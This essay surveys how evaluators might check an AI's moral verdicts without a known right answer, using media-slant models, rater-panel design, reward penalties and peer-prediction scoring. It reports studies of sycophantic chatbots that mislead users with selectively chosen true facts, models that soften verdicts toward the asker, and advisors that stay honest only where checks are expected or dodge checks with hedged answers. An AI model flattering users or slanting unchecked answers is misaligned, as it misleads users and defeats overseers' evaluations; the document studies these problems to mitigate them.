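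Collina and colleagues tested the assumption on 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark. A language model with a handwritten prompt played the human, and 100 reworded versions of that prompt played the AI systems. The best weighted average came substantially closer to the simulated human than the best single system did. The best weighted average can never do worse than the best single system, because it can put all its weight on that system, so only the size of the improvement is informative. Rewording a prompt also tends to scatter errors around the original, which makes them easy to average away. A more relevant result used real survey answers and found that weighted averages of several models' opinions matched individual people better than any one model did. But this result is about whether a mixture of models can represent a person's opinions, and those opinions may be mistaken.

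### What could verify a moral verdict

Any person or process that scores a verdict afterward without access to the right answer is just another audience with its own prior, and an advisor who expects to be scored this way will lean toward that prior instead of the original audience's. There are at least four possible ways to verify a moral verdict, and whether each one qualifies depends partly on what makes a moral verdict right.

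**Factual premises.** A bank statement or an old message can verify whether the flatmate paid in March or promised to. That may settle the quarrel if the two of them disagree only about the facts. But an AI can get every fact right and still excuse the woman by giving too much weight to how stressed she was that month, and checking the facts would not reveal that error.

**Outcomes.** The AI may predict that an apology will repair the friendship, and the woman can see whether it does. The result verifies the moral verdict only on the view that consequences make an act right, and even then only roughly, since a good decision can turn out badly. A driver who gets home safely after drinking has still done something wrong. She also sees only the results of the choice she made, so if she never apologises, nobody learns what an apology would have done.

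A developer could build outcomes into approval training by asking raters to score advice after they know what followed from it. This would stop raters from rewarding confident predictions that turn out to be false. Waiting for real outcomes takes time, so a developer might have a model simulate them. But the simulation may not be an independent check on the advice. If the AI that advised the woman also predicts how the apology would go, it may repeat the mistakes it made in its advice.

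**The rater's own later judgment.** On the ideal-reflection view, the woman's opinion after hearing her flatmate's side is an imperfect measure of the truth, so it counts as partial verification. If she gets no new information, her opinion a week later might be calmer, but she is still the same audience with the same prior.

New information also has to be strong enough to change her mind. Suppose she is 70% sure that the flatmate was at fault and then hears the flatmate's account, which points an impartial listener to the right answer 80% of the time. If it points to her own fault, she will be 63% sure that she was to blame and will prefer an answer that blamed her. If such accounts are right only 65% of the time, she will still be 56% sure that the flatmate was to blame and will go on preferring the answer that agreed with her. And if the AI has already made her 90% sure, even the better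 account will leave her 69% sure that the flatmate was at fault. Her later judgment would then partly reflect the AI's influence, and a check on the AI must not depend on that. Asking her to judge after hearing the flatmate but before reading any verdict would avoid this.

Evaluators could include moral questions treated as settled, because nearly everyone agrees or a profession has a firm rule, and score the AI against the settled answer. Where raters already hold that view, honest and slanted advisors will give the same answer, so the check can't distinguish them. It is more useful with a user who is mistaken about his own case, such as a landlord who thinks he may enter a tenant's bedroom whenever he likes. The settled answer then comes from outside and contradicts what he already believes.

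Someone who thinks moral truth doesn't depend on opinion will still see the settled answer as the verdict of a second, larger audience, though perhaps a well-informed one. The southern editorials on lynching that Ames describes almost universally condoned it, according to Gentzkow and Shapiro. An evaluator who took local opinion as settled would have marked them correct. A settled case is good evidence only if people settled it for reasons that don't depend on who was being asked.

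None of these candidates fully checks a verdict about who should have paid the bill. Factual premises come closest, so an evaluator could verify the most by breaking a verdict into as many factual claims as possible. The rest needs methods that work without verification, such as scoring rules that compare several people's reports with one another.

### Checks the system can see coming

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the newspaper knows the probability of a check but not which stories readers will later check. If it knew which ones, it would report those honestly and slant the rest. Suppose an evaluator can check 40% of reports, and the newspaper reports honestly when the chance of a check is above 38%. Random checks then make all the reporting honest. If the evaluator instead uses the same number of checks to cover every factual dispute and no moral ones, and the newspaper can tell them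 apart, it will be honest about the facts but still misreport 21% of its contrary evidence on the moral questions. This policy catches no more mistakes than random checking, and it leaves more than half the reports under no threat of a check.

A trained model can behave this way without working out who is checking. If raters check dates and sums but judge questions of blame by their prior beliefs, the model can learn to get dates and sums right while agreeing with the raters about blame. Adding more checked arithmetic to the training data would not improve its verdict on the flatmate unless habits learned on one kind of question carry over to the other.

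The checked moral cases therefore have to look like the unchecked ones. Settled cases often don't, because asking whether it is wrong to rob a neighbour is obviously different from asking who is right in a quarrel over a bill. One possibility is to collect disputes that a record later settled, such as a message in which one flatmate agreed to pay, and to show the AI only what the parties said before the record came to light. Nothing in the prompt would show that these cases can be checked. But they would all depend on a fact, so a model that slants only how it weighs the facts could still pass.

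### Advice that prevents its own check

Advice may also affect whether it can be checked. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, give the example of someone who advises a friend not to invest in a start-up. If the start-up then gets no money, nobody will learn whether it would have succeeded.

In the model, an expert of unknown ability gives advice, and the audience learns more about the truth the more it believes the favourable answer. Suppose investors think a start-up has a 40% chance of success, and an analyst whose evidence is right 80% of the time finds evidence in its favour. She now thinks it is 73% likely to succeed. If she recommends it, people invest and the result shows whether she was right. If she advises against it, investors will think she was 86% likely to be right, and because they don't invest, they will see no result that could change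 their minds. An analyst who wants to seem able therefore advises against a company she expects to do well. If everyone learned the outcome whatever she said, she would recommend the company.

Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry, because it stops experts from credibly recommending anything that people already doubt. A better reputation can make the problem worse. Suppose a start-up will get some investment, and so reveal its quality, unless investors put its chance of success below 25%. An analyst whose evidence is right 65% of the time can't push their estimate that low, so she can't prevent the check and gains nothing by misreporting. An analyst whose evidence is right 80% of the time can push it to 14%. Investors can therefore rely on the weaker analyst to recommend the start-up when her evidence favours it, but not on the stronger one. Adding a second expert can help if one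 alone could have prevented the check, but may make things worse if only the two together could.

An AI's verdict on the flatmate could affect whether the woman ever hears the other side. Cheng and colleagues' participants were less willing to repair a relationship after talking to the supportive AI than to the critical one, so a woman who is told she was right may never have the conversation that would have shown her otherwise. A verdict that blames her is more likely to send her back to her flatmate, who may tell her something that shows the verdict was wrong. If developers later collected the opinions of users who had learned more, they would check critical verdicts more often than flattering ones, even without intending to.

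#### More checking can mean more silence

*Media silence, feedback power and reputation* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2014) models a newspaper that finds evidence of a scandal and can publish it or print something safe. Only publishing can start an investigation that reveals the truth. Readers think a scandal and no scandal equally likely, so they have no prior leaning for the newspaper to agree with. The newspaper still suppresses some scandals, and it suppresses more when publishing is more likely to lead to an investigation.

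A newspaper with a reputation of 0.5 and evidence that is right 80% of the time suppresses about 6% of its evidence of scandal if publishing leads to a check half the time, and 12.5% if it always does. With a reputation of 0.75 and evidence that is right 60% of the time, it suppresses all its evidence of scandal if a check always follows. More checking increases suppression here, whereas it always helped in Proposition 1, because in that model the chance of a check was the same whichever story the newspaper printed.

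Sometimes checking the safe story too makes newspapers honest again, at least those with good evidence. Suppose a published scandal leads to a check half the time, and the newspaper's reputation is 0.5. If readers learn the truth about 5% of the scandals it suppresses, it is honest only if its evidence is right more than 85% of the time. If they learn the truth about 20% of them, 64% is enough. An evaluator should therefore try to check agreeing and disagreeing verdicts equally often. A system that examines an answer only after a user complains will mostly check disagreeing verdicts, since few people complain about being told they were right.

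Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2018), in *Reputation and news suppression in the media industry*, add competing newspapers and find that they publish well-supported scandals but still suppress weaker ones. Newspapers with good reputations or a lot of influence suppress more. They give the example of Newsweek, which in January 1998 held back its story about President Clinton and Monica Lewinsky. Its editor later said that an error could have been "a mortal blow" to the magazine's reputation. The much smaller Drudge Report published the story. They also show that readers can be better off with the cautious newspaper if a false accusation does more harm than a missed scandal. For the same reason, an AI may be right to hesitate before accusing someone it has never heard from.

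An advisor can also avoid a check by giving no verdict. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that the newspaper with the story always prints a report, but they note that a normal newspaper might prefer to print nothing so that readers can't catch it in an error. If high-quality newspapers always report what they find, silence will count against a newspaper, but only if readers know that it had something to report. An AI can similarly avoid a verdict on who is to blame by saying that both people have a point. An evaluator who scores only clear verdicts will miss these answers, and one who marks them all wrong will push the AI to guess when the story it was given doesn't settle the matter. As in Backus and Little's model, the evaluator needs to know whether the question could have been answered.

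### True statements that mislead

Checking an AI's factual claims still leaves it free to choose which facts to mention. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) study how much damage this can do in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They use "delusional spiralling" to mean becoming dangerously confident in a bizarre belief during long conversations with a chatbot. In their model, a user who starts out undecided on an ordinary question, such as whether vaccines are safe, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

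In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing each answer with the probability she assigns to it. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5, and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A sycophantic chatbot tells her whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make something up. A factual sycophant reports only true facts, but picks the one that best supports her opinion.

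When she states the wrong opinion, an impartial chatbot gives her a fact that supports it 40% of the time. The factual sycophant does so whenever at least one of the two facts supports it, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she thinks the chatbot is impartial, each supporting fact multiplies the odds she gives to the wrong answer by 1.5, and each contrary fact divides them by 1.5. Ten typical rounds in which she states the wrong opinion would take her from 50% to about 76% sure of it, even though every statement she heard was true.

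Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several rates of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with one that always invented facts. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made it less common, but still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

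A warned user knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but had to work out how often this one did so. If she was certain that the factual sycophant always picked the most agreeable fact, she would give a supporting fact less weight (it would raise the odds by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.5) and a contrary fact more weight (a factor of 2.25). If she was unsure, she could give either kind of fact too much or too little weight. The warning greatly reduced the number of spirals but didn't eliminate them. When the chatbot could invent facts, the most sycophantic versions did less harm than moderately sycophantic ones, because the user soon noticed the pattern.

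When the user had been warned, the chatbot that told only the truth caused more spirals than the one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces than inventions, so the user takes longer to become suspicious.

Chandra and colleagues chose plausible parameters for these simulations but didn't estimate them from real conversations. Increasing the simulated user's initial confidence in the truth made spirals rarer without changing how the conditions compared. Real users may also be less careful than the simulated one. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who continued to spiral even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

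A moral verdict leaves even more room for selection, because it depends on which details of a quarrel deserve attention. The AI could truthfully remind the woman that her flatmate had been late with the rent twice, but leave out that she herself had promised to cover this bill. An evaluator who checked each sentence would find nothing wrong. They would have to look for omissions, for instance by giving the AI the same facts from the flatmate's side and seeing which ones it mentions.

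## Controlling what evaluators see and who they are

An evaluator who can't find out who should have paid the bill can still choose who scores the verdict and what the scorers know. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the right mix of readers is enough to stop a newspaper from slanting its coverage, even if readers hardly ever learn the truth.

### Readers who disagree with each other

So far, everyone in the town has thought the mayor innocent. Suppose instead that half the readers are 70% sure he is innocent, the other half are 70% sure he is guilty, and the newspaper is undecided. If readers expect honest reporting and the newspaper clears the mayor, its reputation rises from 0.5 to 0.53 among those who thought him innocent and falls to 0.44 among the rest. If it accuses him, the figures are reversed. Its average reputation across all readers is 0.486 either way, so it gains nothing by withholding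 evidence, and even a tiny chance that its story will be checked gives it a reason to print what it found.

Slant also can't last in such a town. If readers expected the newspaper to bury 21% of its evidence against the mayor, its average reputation would be 0.54 after accusing him and 0.44 after clearing him. The newspaper would do better by accusing him, so it would stop burying the evidence.

Proposition 5 in Gentzkow and Shapiro adds a second newspaper and assumes that each person reads only one. If both newspapers have equal numbers of each kind of reader, both are honest. It can also happen that everyone reads one honest newspaper while the other slants its stories and has no readers. But if everyone who thinks the mayor is innocent reads one newspaper and everyone else reads the other, each newspaper's readers all agree, as in a town where everybody agrees, and each newspaper slants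 toward its own readers.

These readers have no reason to swap. Someone who thinks the mayor innocent expects a normal newspaper that leans her way to be right 77.9% of the time, and one that leans the other way only 69.5%. She would prefer an honest newspaper, which would be right 80% of the time, but neither newspaper gains by becoming honest while all its readers agree. We can't tell from the proposition which of these outcomes to expect.

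It also covers only groups of equal size. Extending the example to unequal groups, and assuming that profits rise in proportion to reputation, gives these figures for a single newspaper:

| Readers who are 70% sure of innocence (the rest are 70% sure of guilt) | Evidence against the mayor buried if nobody checks | Chance of a check needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | Any chance above zero |
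| 60% | 4% | 5% |
| 80% | 12% | 14% |
| 100% | 21% | 21% |

A rough balance therefore removes most of the slant, but the two sides also have to be equally confident. If half the readers are 70% sure of innocence and the other half only 60% sure of guilt, clearing the mayor gains the newspaper 0.089 of reputation among the surer readers and loses it 0.041 among the others, so it still leans toward innocence.

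If every reader shares the same mistaken belief, no reader will counter it. The southern editors who condoned lynching were in this position. The people the mobs threatened presumably disagreed with the editorials, but the newspapers did not depend on them for revenue.

### Rater panels and personal assistants

A developer could copy the balanced town by asking raters who they think was at fault in the quarrel over the bill before showing them any answers. If 70 raters in 100 blame the flatmate, the developer can count each of the other 30 raters' choices about 2.3 times. If raters choose the verdict they already believed, the weighted choices would then split evenly, and the answer blaming the flatmate would lose its 0.85-point lead in reward.

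Only what the raters learn from the answers remains. Suppose an honest advisor is 1.5 times as likely to think of an argument if the flatmate was at fault as if the flatmate was not. Hearing it moves raters who were 70% sure that the flatmate was to blame to 78%, and raters who were 30% sure to 39%. A panel split evenly between the two groups now puts the chance at 58% on average, so it favours the answer the argument supports. A panel of only people who started at 30% would still favour the other answer.

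Balancing the panel has drawbacks, though. If raters learn nothing from the arguments, the training has no effect on the verdict, and a model that already sided with users too often will keep doing so. The majority may also be right. It would make little sense to split a panel on drunk driving evenly between people who condemn it and people who don't. The developer has to decide which questions are open enough to balance, which is itself a moral judgment. A balanced panel also doesn't help if raters on both sides prefer answers that support whoever is asking.

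A personalised assistant is closer to the town with separate newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that a single company may also adapt to different audiences. After September 11, 2001, CNN displayed an American flag prominently on its domestic channel but quickly dropped it from the international one. An assistant that remembers its users can adapt to each person, so opposing audiences never have to share a report. A developer could train it on a perfectly balanced set of users and still reward it for telling each one what they already believed.

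In one test from *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, a model grades whether an answer validates the user's opinions or values merely to please them. The grading instructions count staying neutral as good behaviour, which is sensible for matters of taste. But an assistant that refused to say who was at fault would also do well, even if the story clearly showed that the user was.

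### When seeing the decision makes the expert conform

Balancing changes who the evaluators are, but we can also change what they see. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between seeing what an expert did and seeing how it turned out. Suppose investors hire a fund manager to decide whether to buy a share that is equally likely to rise or fall. Half of all managers are good and half are bad, and no manager knows which kind she is. A good manager's research always recognises a share that will rise, but is no better than a coin toss on one that will fall. A bad manager's research is no better than a coin toss on either.

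Evidence in favour of buying is then a sign of ability, because good managers find it 75% of the time and bad managers 50% of the time. If investors see her decisions and expect her to follow her research, Bayes' rule gives these reputations, starting from 0.5:

| | Share rises | Share falls |
|---|---|---|
| She buys | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| She doesn't buy | 0 | 0.5 |

Buying is never worse for her and sometimes better, so she would buy whatever her research showed. Honest behaviour is therefore not an equilibrium. She ends up ignoring her research and making the right decision half the time, and investors learn nothing about her.

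Now suppose investors see only whether she made the right decision, as when a fund publishes its returns but not its holdings. Success raises her reputation to 0.6 and failure lowers it to 0.33, so she wants to be right and follows her research. Hiding the decision therefore helps investors, because she is right more often (62.5% of the time) and they learn something about her ability.

Prat shows that hiding decisions from evaluators helps only when one finding is much better evidence of ability than the other. If good managers also recognised at least three quarters of the shares that would fall, they would be honest even if investors could see their decisions, and investors would learn more by seeing those decisions. Prat also finds that the less often people can see results, the less they should see of decisions, because "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure."

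Some evidence comes from a 1992 study by Lakonishok and colleagues, which found that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professionals monitored the pension funds more closely. Pension fund investors discuss strategy with their managers, whereas mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. Prat says only that the result is consistent with his theory, and the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

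People think the share is equally likely to rise or fall, so the fund manager conforms to their expectations of how a good manager acts, not to their beliefs about the share. Balancing the panel of raters wouldn't prevent this kind of conformity. If raters on both sides of the quarrel think a wise advisor usually finds fault with both people, an AI will earn their approval by finding fault with both, whatever the story shows.

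A rater who reads the AI's verdict on the bill sees the decision but never its result, which is the worst case in Prat's model. Hiding the verdict leaves her with only the AI's reasoning, which the AI also chose to present. Unlike the investors who see returns, she still has no result to judge. If she sees the verdict but doesn't know who asked or what that person thinks, she can't reward the AI for agreeing with the user, though the AI can still gain by agreeing with her.

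*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* models a committee whose members discuss a question and then vote. If outsiders can't see the discussion, members vote according to the group's combined evidence, even if their individual votes are public. If outsiders can see both the discussion and the votes, they will notice anyone who changes her position, so each member votes according to her own evidence. Less able members do this even if they now think that vote is wrong. A panel of raters that discusses moral cases should probably keep its discussions private.

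### Removing the user's stake before the model answers

The developer can also hide information from the AI. A separate model could first rewrite the woman's message as an account of two flatmates, A and B, leaving out which of them is asking, what she thinks and how she feels. The AI would then judge this account. Another step would turn the verdict into a reply to her, and could change the tone but not the conclusion.

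In the closest test, Li and colleagues had models judge the same Reddit posts as a stranger's and as the user's own. In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone who had been a jerk at college, said nothing, and pushed the other jurors during deliberations. The defendant got 18 years. A model called this highly unethical and potentially illegal when the post was presented as a stranger's. When replying to the juror, it mainly said the situation must have been surprising, though it mentioned that jurors should be impartial. Its reply was softer still when it was also told that the juror had been feeling sad.

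Removing the user's stake might recover many of the 28% to 46% of critical verdicts that models dropped when replying to the author, although some of that gap may exist because the models were explicitly asked to evaluate the stranger. The user's emotional state has to be removed too, since mentioning any of seven emotions made Gemini 2.5 Flash drop another 17 to 25 percentage points of its critical verdicts. Filtering the assistant's stored notes may not be enough, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 softened more when users described their feelings in the chat than when a background note did.

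Li and colleagues didn't rewrite the posts or send the strangers' verdicts back to the people who wrote them, and there seems to be no published test of the full procedure on moral questions. Each step could fail. The rewriting model might keep the woman's framing or drop a relevant fact, such as her being ill when the bill arrived. Even a perfect rewrite would contain only the facts she chose to tell. The model that delivers the verdict might soften it so much that she misses it.

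### Telling the dispute from each side

Evaluators can check for this lean by writing the same facts as two first-person accounts, one by the woman and one by the flatmate, and giving them to the AI in separate chats. A model fails if it blames the absent person in both chats. The ELEPHANT benchmark uses a version of this test.

Two accounts can also help estimate what the AI would say without the lean. Suppose its log-odds that the flatmate was at fault are e on the facts alone, and that it shifts them by b toward whoever is speaking. Then

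logit(her account) = e + b

logit(flatmate's account) = e − b

The average of the two log-odds is e, the AI's estimate without the lean, and half their difference is b, the lean. If the AI puts the chance that a user's flatmate was at fault at 80% when the user asks and 40% when the flatmate asks, the lean is 0.9 and the estimate without it is 62%. This works only if the AI leans equally toward both speakers and both accounts contain the same facts.

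A developer could also require the AI to give both parties the same verdict, and reward it by their combined ratings. This would recreate the town where opposing groups read the same newspaper. If each party was 70% sure that the other was at fault, both verdicts would earn the same reward. But if the flatmate was much surer than the woman, the AI would earn more by siding with the flatmate, so the method would still favor the more certain party.

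A judge who always blames whoever owes money is consistent across the two accounts, and so is one who always says that both people were at fault. Neither kind of consistency shows good judgment, so evaluators need to count these cases separately. Beyond ELEPHANT, there seem to be no published results from 2025 or 2026 on training moral verdicts with paired accounts and then testing whether the verdicts improved. In ordinary use, the AI also lacks the other person's account, which the method needs. It could imagine one, but it would have to guess the facts that the woman left out.

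### Having someone else rate the answer

In author-coupled labelling, the person who writes the prompt also judges the replies, whereas in independent labelling someone else judges them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic rewards and models, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will prefer the answer that repeats it.

Suppose that authors in the woman's position choose the answer blaming the flatmate 80% of the time, and strangers choose it 55% of the time. Using strangers' choices instead of the authors' cuts that answer's lead in reward from 1.39 points to 0.20. With β at 1, a model that began by siding with her in 10% of its answers would end up doing so in 12% instead of 31%. Independent labelling works best with a neutral account, because strangers may believe a persuasive account from her almost as firmly as she does. They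 may also prefer a kind answer out of sympathy.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. A direct test would randomly assign the same pairs of answers to the prompt's author or to a stranger and compare their choices, but no such experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It compared how much the preferred answers and the others validated the user in 41,783 items from three public datasets. Overall, the preferred answers were only slightly more validating. They were often more validating in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own questions, and in HH-RLHF, but often less so in Community Alignment, which collected choices from annotators in five countries. The datasets differ in their questions, their raters and how many answers people compared at once, so we can't attribute the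 difference to who did the rating.

#### Sycophancy that no rater chose

Independent raters can't fix sycophancy that doesn't come from raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines the data used to train OLMo 3. For about half of that data, the developers had a large model write every preferred answer and a very small model write every rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to drop a correct answer when a user objected.

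Almost none of the data showed a user objecting to a fact, and the preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Yet after preference training, the share of correct answers that OLMo 3 dropped under pressure rose from 12% to 32%. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 only on the half of the data written by one pair of models, the share was 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, it was 0.6%. Across 15 versions trained on answers from different pairs of models, the ratio of one model's sycophancy to the other's explained about three quarters of the variation in the result.

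Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible didn't help, so the cause was probably spread across the whole dataset. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing models with similar levels of sycophancy to write the preferred and rejected answers. Sycophancy also rose less when a judge chose among answers from many models. Their experiments covered only factual questions and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues, using a different test, found only a small rise for OLMo 3 at this stage, so the size of the effect seems to depend on how it is measured. Still, a developer who recruits a balanced panel of evaluators could undo the benefit by having models with different levels of sycophancy write the answers.

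### Grading arguments with the conclusion hidden

People tend to judge evidence partly by its conclusion, as the students in the death penalty experiment did. To avoid this, an evaluator could ask the AI for its reasons separately from its verdict, delete any sentence that reveals the verdict, and have raters score the remaining reasons. The raters might check whether the reasons fit the facts, whether they cover both people's interests and whether each step follows. The evaluator would then reveal the verdict and ask whether the reasons support it.

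The last step matters because an AI could otherwise earn full marks for a careful discussion and then side with the user anyway. But it also brings back the problem, since a rater who dislikes the verdict may decide that it doesn't follow from the reasons. One solution is to use two groups of raters. The first group scores the reasons, and the second reads them without the AI's verdict and says which verdict they best support. The evaluator then compares the second group's answer with the AI's verdict.

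Raters can often guess the verdict, though. When an argument dwells on the flatmate's broken promise, they can tell that the AI won't blame the woman. If the AI removes every such clue, it may be left with a list of considerations that fit either verdict, and raters would be rewarding the list. The AI would then be under pressure to conform to the style of reasoning that raters associate with wisdom, rather than to their verdict.

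Participants in *Critical or Compliant?* reported more errors in faultless reasoning when they disagreed with the verdict, which gives some reason to try hiding the verdict from evaluators. A direct test would give raters the same moral reasoning with and without its conclusion and compare the scores. No published test of this kind from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist.

### Penalising agreement

Developers can also leave the raters alone and correct the reward afterwards. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops approval training from increasing sycophancy. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. For prompts in which the user's stated or implied view is false, they require that the trained model agree no more often than the starting model did. Theorem 6 identifies the model that meets this requirement while staying as close as possible to what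 ordinary training would have produced. The developer can get it by training with the reward

r(y) − λA(y)

where

λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁ / m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If every agreeing answer has a 0.85-point lead, the penalty λ is 0.85, and a model that sided with a mistaken user in 10% of its answers before training will still do so in 10% afterward. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so training can still favour the clearer or more helpful ones.

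Average rewards can understate the penalty needed. In the earlier example, one agreeing answer in twenty scored far above the rest. Agreeing answers had the lower average, but with β at 1 the correct penalty is still about 1.6 points.

Calculating λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false views. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and selecting the highest-scoring answers. But Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their own correction, so it is unknown whether it keeps more of the benefits of approval training than a cruder penalty would. The correction only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so it would do little for a model that already agreed with mistaken users most of the time.

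#### When the user is right

The correction applies only to prompts where the user is wrong. On a moral question, the developer usually doesn't know which prompts those are. Applying the penalty to every prompt would make the model less willing to agree with people who are right.

Suppose that 70% of users are right about their quarrels. Before approval training, the model agrees with 80% of the users who are right and 10% of those who are wrong, so its verdict is correct 83% of the time. Agreeing answers have a 0.85-point lead, β is 1, and the developer can subtract a penalty from all of them:

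| Penalty on every agreeing answer | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong | Verdicts correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 21% | 87% |
| 0.85 points | 80% | 10% | 83% |
| 2 points | 56% | 3% | 68% |

The largest penalty nearly eliminates sycophancy but gives the worst verdicts, though a benchmark containing only mistaken users would rank it best. Even the penalty that exactly cancels the lead lowers overall accuracy here, because users are usually right, so leaning toward them often helps. The comparison would change if most users were wrong, or if wrongly supporting someone did much more harm than wrongly criticising them.

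In the preference data that Blank and colleagues studied, when only one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. When the premise was true, the endorsing answer was preferred 87.3% of the time. These preferences mostly favored accuracy, so a blanket penalty on agreement would work against them.

The penalty also depends on detecting agreement, which can be difficult when an answer hints at support without stating it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds a reward from separately graded written criteria, so a developer can find the one for sycophancy and penalise it. In the test, models evaluated the same text after the user said they liked or disliked it. The correction reduced the gap between the two evaluations for all three models and on types of text left out of training, but did not eliminate it. The paper attributes the remaining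 gap partly to imprecise grading, since even a large penalty can favour the more sycophantic answer if the grader mistakenly gives it a lower sycophancy score.

That test suggests a better target than agreement. The quality of a text doesn't depend on whether the user likes it, so a model should be penalised for changing its evaluation to match the user's opinion, whichever user it ends up agreeing with. In the quarrel over the bill, the developer would keep the facts the same and compare the AI's verdict when the woman says she was right with its verdict when she says she was wrong. An AI that agreed with her only because the facts supported her would not be penalised. The method works only if her opinion adds no information to those facts, and it wouldn't catch an AI that shared its raters' mistaken belief about who should pay.

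## Scoring rules that reward informative agreement

Even on a balanced panel, a rater may report what she expects others to say instead of what she found in the story. An evaluator who doesn't know the right answers can't pay her for accuracy, but can pay her according to how her reports compare with other people's. Economists and computer scientists call this peer prediction. In these methods, the raters are advisors too. A rater's signal is the verdict that her own reading of the case supports, and the payment should give her a reason to report it.

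### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious payment is a fixed sum whenever two raters give the same answer, a rule that *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls output agreement. Suppose two raters judge whether various actions were permissible. The right answer is "permissible" in 90% of cases, each rater's reading is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both report honestly, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

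0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

An honest rater says "permissible" in 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Someone who always says "permissible" without reading the cases will therefore match an honest rater 74% of the time and earn more than if she had done the work.

The incentive to misreport is strongest for a rater whose own reading suggests that the action was impermissible. By Bayes' rule, she is only 31% sure that it was (0.08 / 0.26), and she expects the other rater to say "permissible" 62% of the time. She therefore does better by hiding what she found and saying "permissible" too, like the newspaper with evidence against a popular mayor. An AI moral judge has the same incentive when developers score it on how often it matches a human label.

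### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a way to correct for chance agreement between raters who judge several similar cases. A rater earns 1 if her report matches another rater's on a case they both judged. She loses 1 if her report on a second case matches his report on a third, unrelated case. Matches between reports on unrelated cases depend only on how often each rater gives each answer, so the deduction removes the agreement expected by chance.

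For two honest raters, the expected payment is

0.68 − (0.74² + 0.26²) ≈ 0.065

A rater who always says "permissible" matches an honest rater 74% of the time on the shared case and 74% of the time on unrelated cases, so she earns 0.

The correction also changes which answer scores best for a rater whose reading of the case points to "impermissible". She thinks there is a 38% chance that the other rater will say "impermissible" about this case, compared with 26% for an unrelated case, so answering honestly raises her score by about 0.12 on average. Saying "permissible" would lower it by the same amount.

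Her dissenting signal is valuable even though her best guess is still "permissible". If 100 raters each reported their best guess, all of them would say "permissible" in every case, and the evaluator would get every impermissible case wrong. If they reported their signals, about 80 of them would say "impermissible" in those cases, and the evaluator could see that something was wrong. The evidence that could correct a common belief is spread among people who each have too little of it to change their minds.

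According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), the correction makes honesty pay the group best when there are two possible answers and any two raters' signals are positively correlated. A quarrel may have three answers, since a rater can blame the woman, the flatmate or both. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues extended the idea in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) by also paying for pairs of different answers that occur together more often than by chance. The evaluator then needs to know which pairs those are, as *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains. If "both" and "the woman" tend to occur with exactly the same answers, a rater loses nothing by reporting one when she saw the other, which would leave room for the evasive verdict that both people had a point.

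The payment is also a noisy measure because each one is 1, 0 or −1. An evaluator would need roughly 430 cases to tell an average of 0.065 from 0 with reasonable confidence. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) argues that incentives for honesty are not enough to decide which method suits a given use. An evaluator who wants to know which raters are good also needs scores that track the quality of their reports.

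### Treating a report as a prediction

The original method, from Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, works on a single case and was published in 2005. Each report counts as a forecast of what another rater will say. The evaluator must know the prior and the raters' accuracy, so that she can work out the forecast each report implies. She then scores it with a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best expected score when they state their true probabilities. One such rule is

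score = log P(other rater's report | her report)

In the example, reporting "impermissible" implies a 38% chance that the other rater will say "impermissible", and reporting "permissible" implies a 22% chance. The dissenting rater's own estimate is 38%. She expects to score −0.67 if she reports honestly and −0.74 if she conforms, so honesty is her best choice as long as the other rater is honest.

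*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) proposes a rule that requires only an estimate of how often each answer usually occurs. The rule pays for a match, and pays more if the answer is rare. If the payment is 1 divided by the answer's usual frequency, the dissenting rater's expected payment is 1.48 for answering honestly (0.385 / 0.26) and 0.83 for conforming (0.615 / 0.74).

### The Bayesian truth serum

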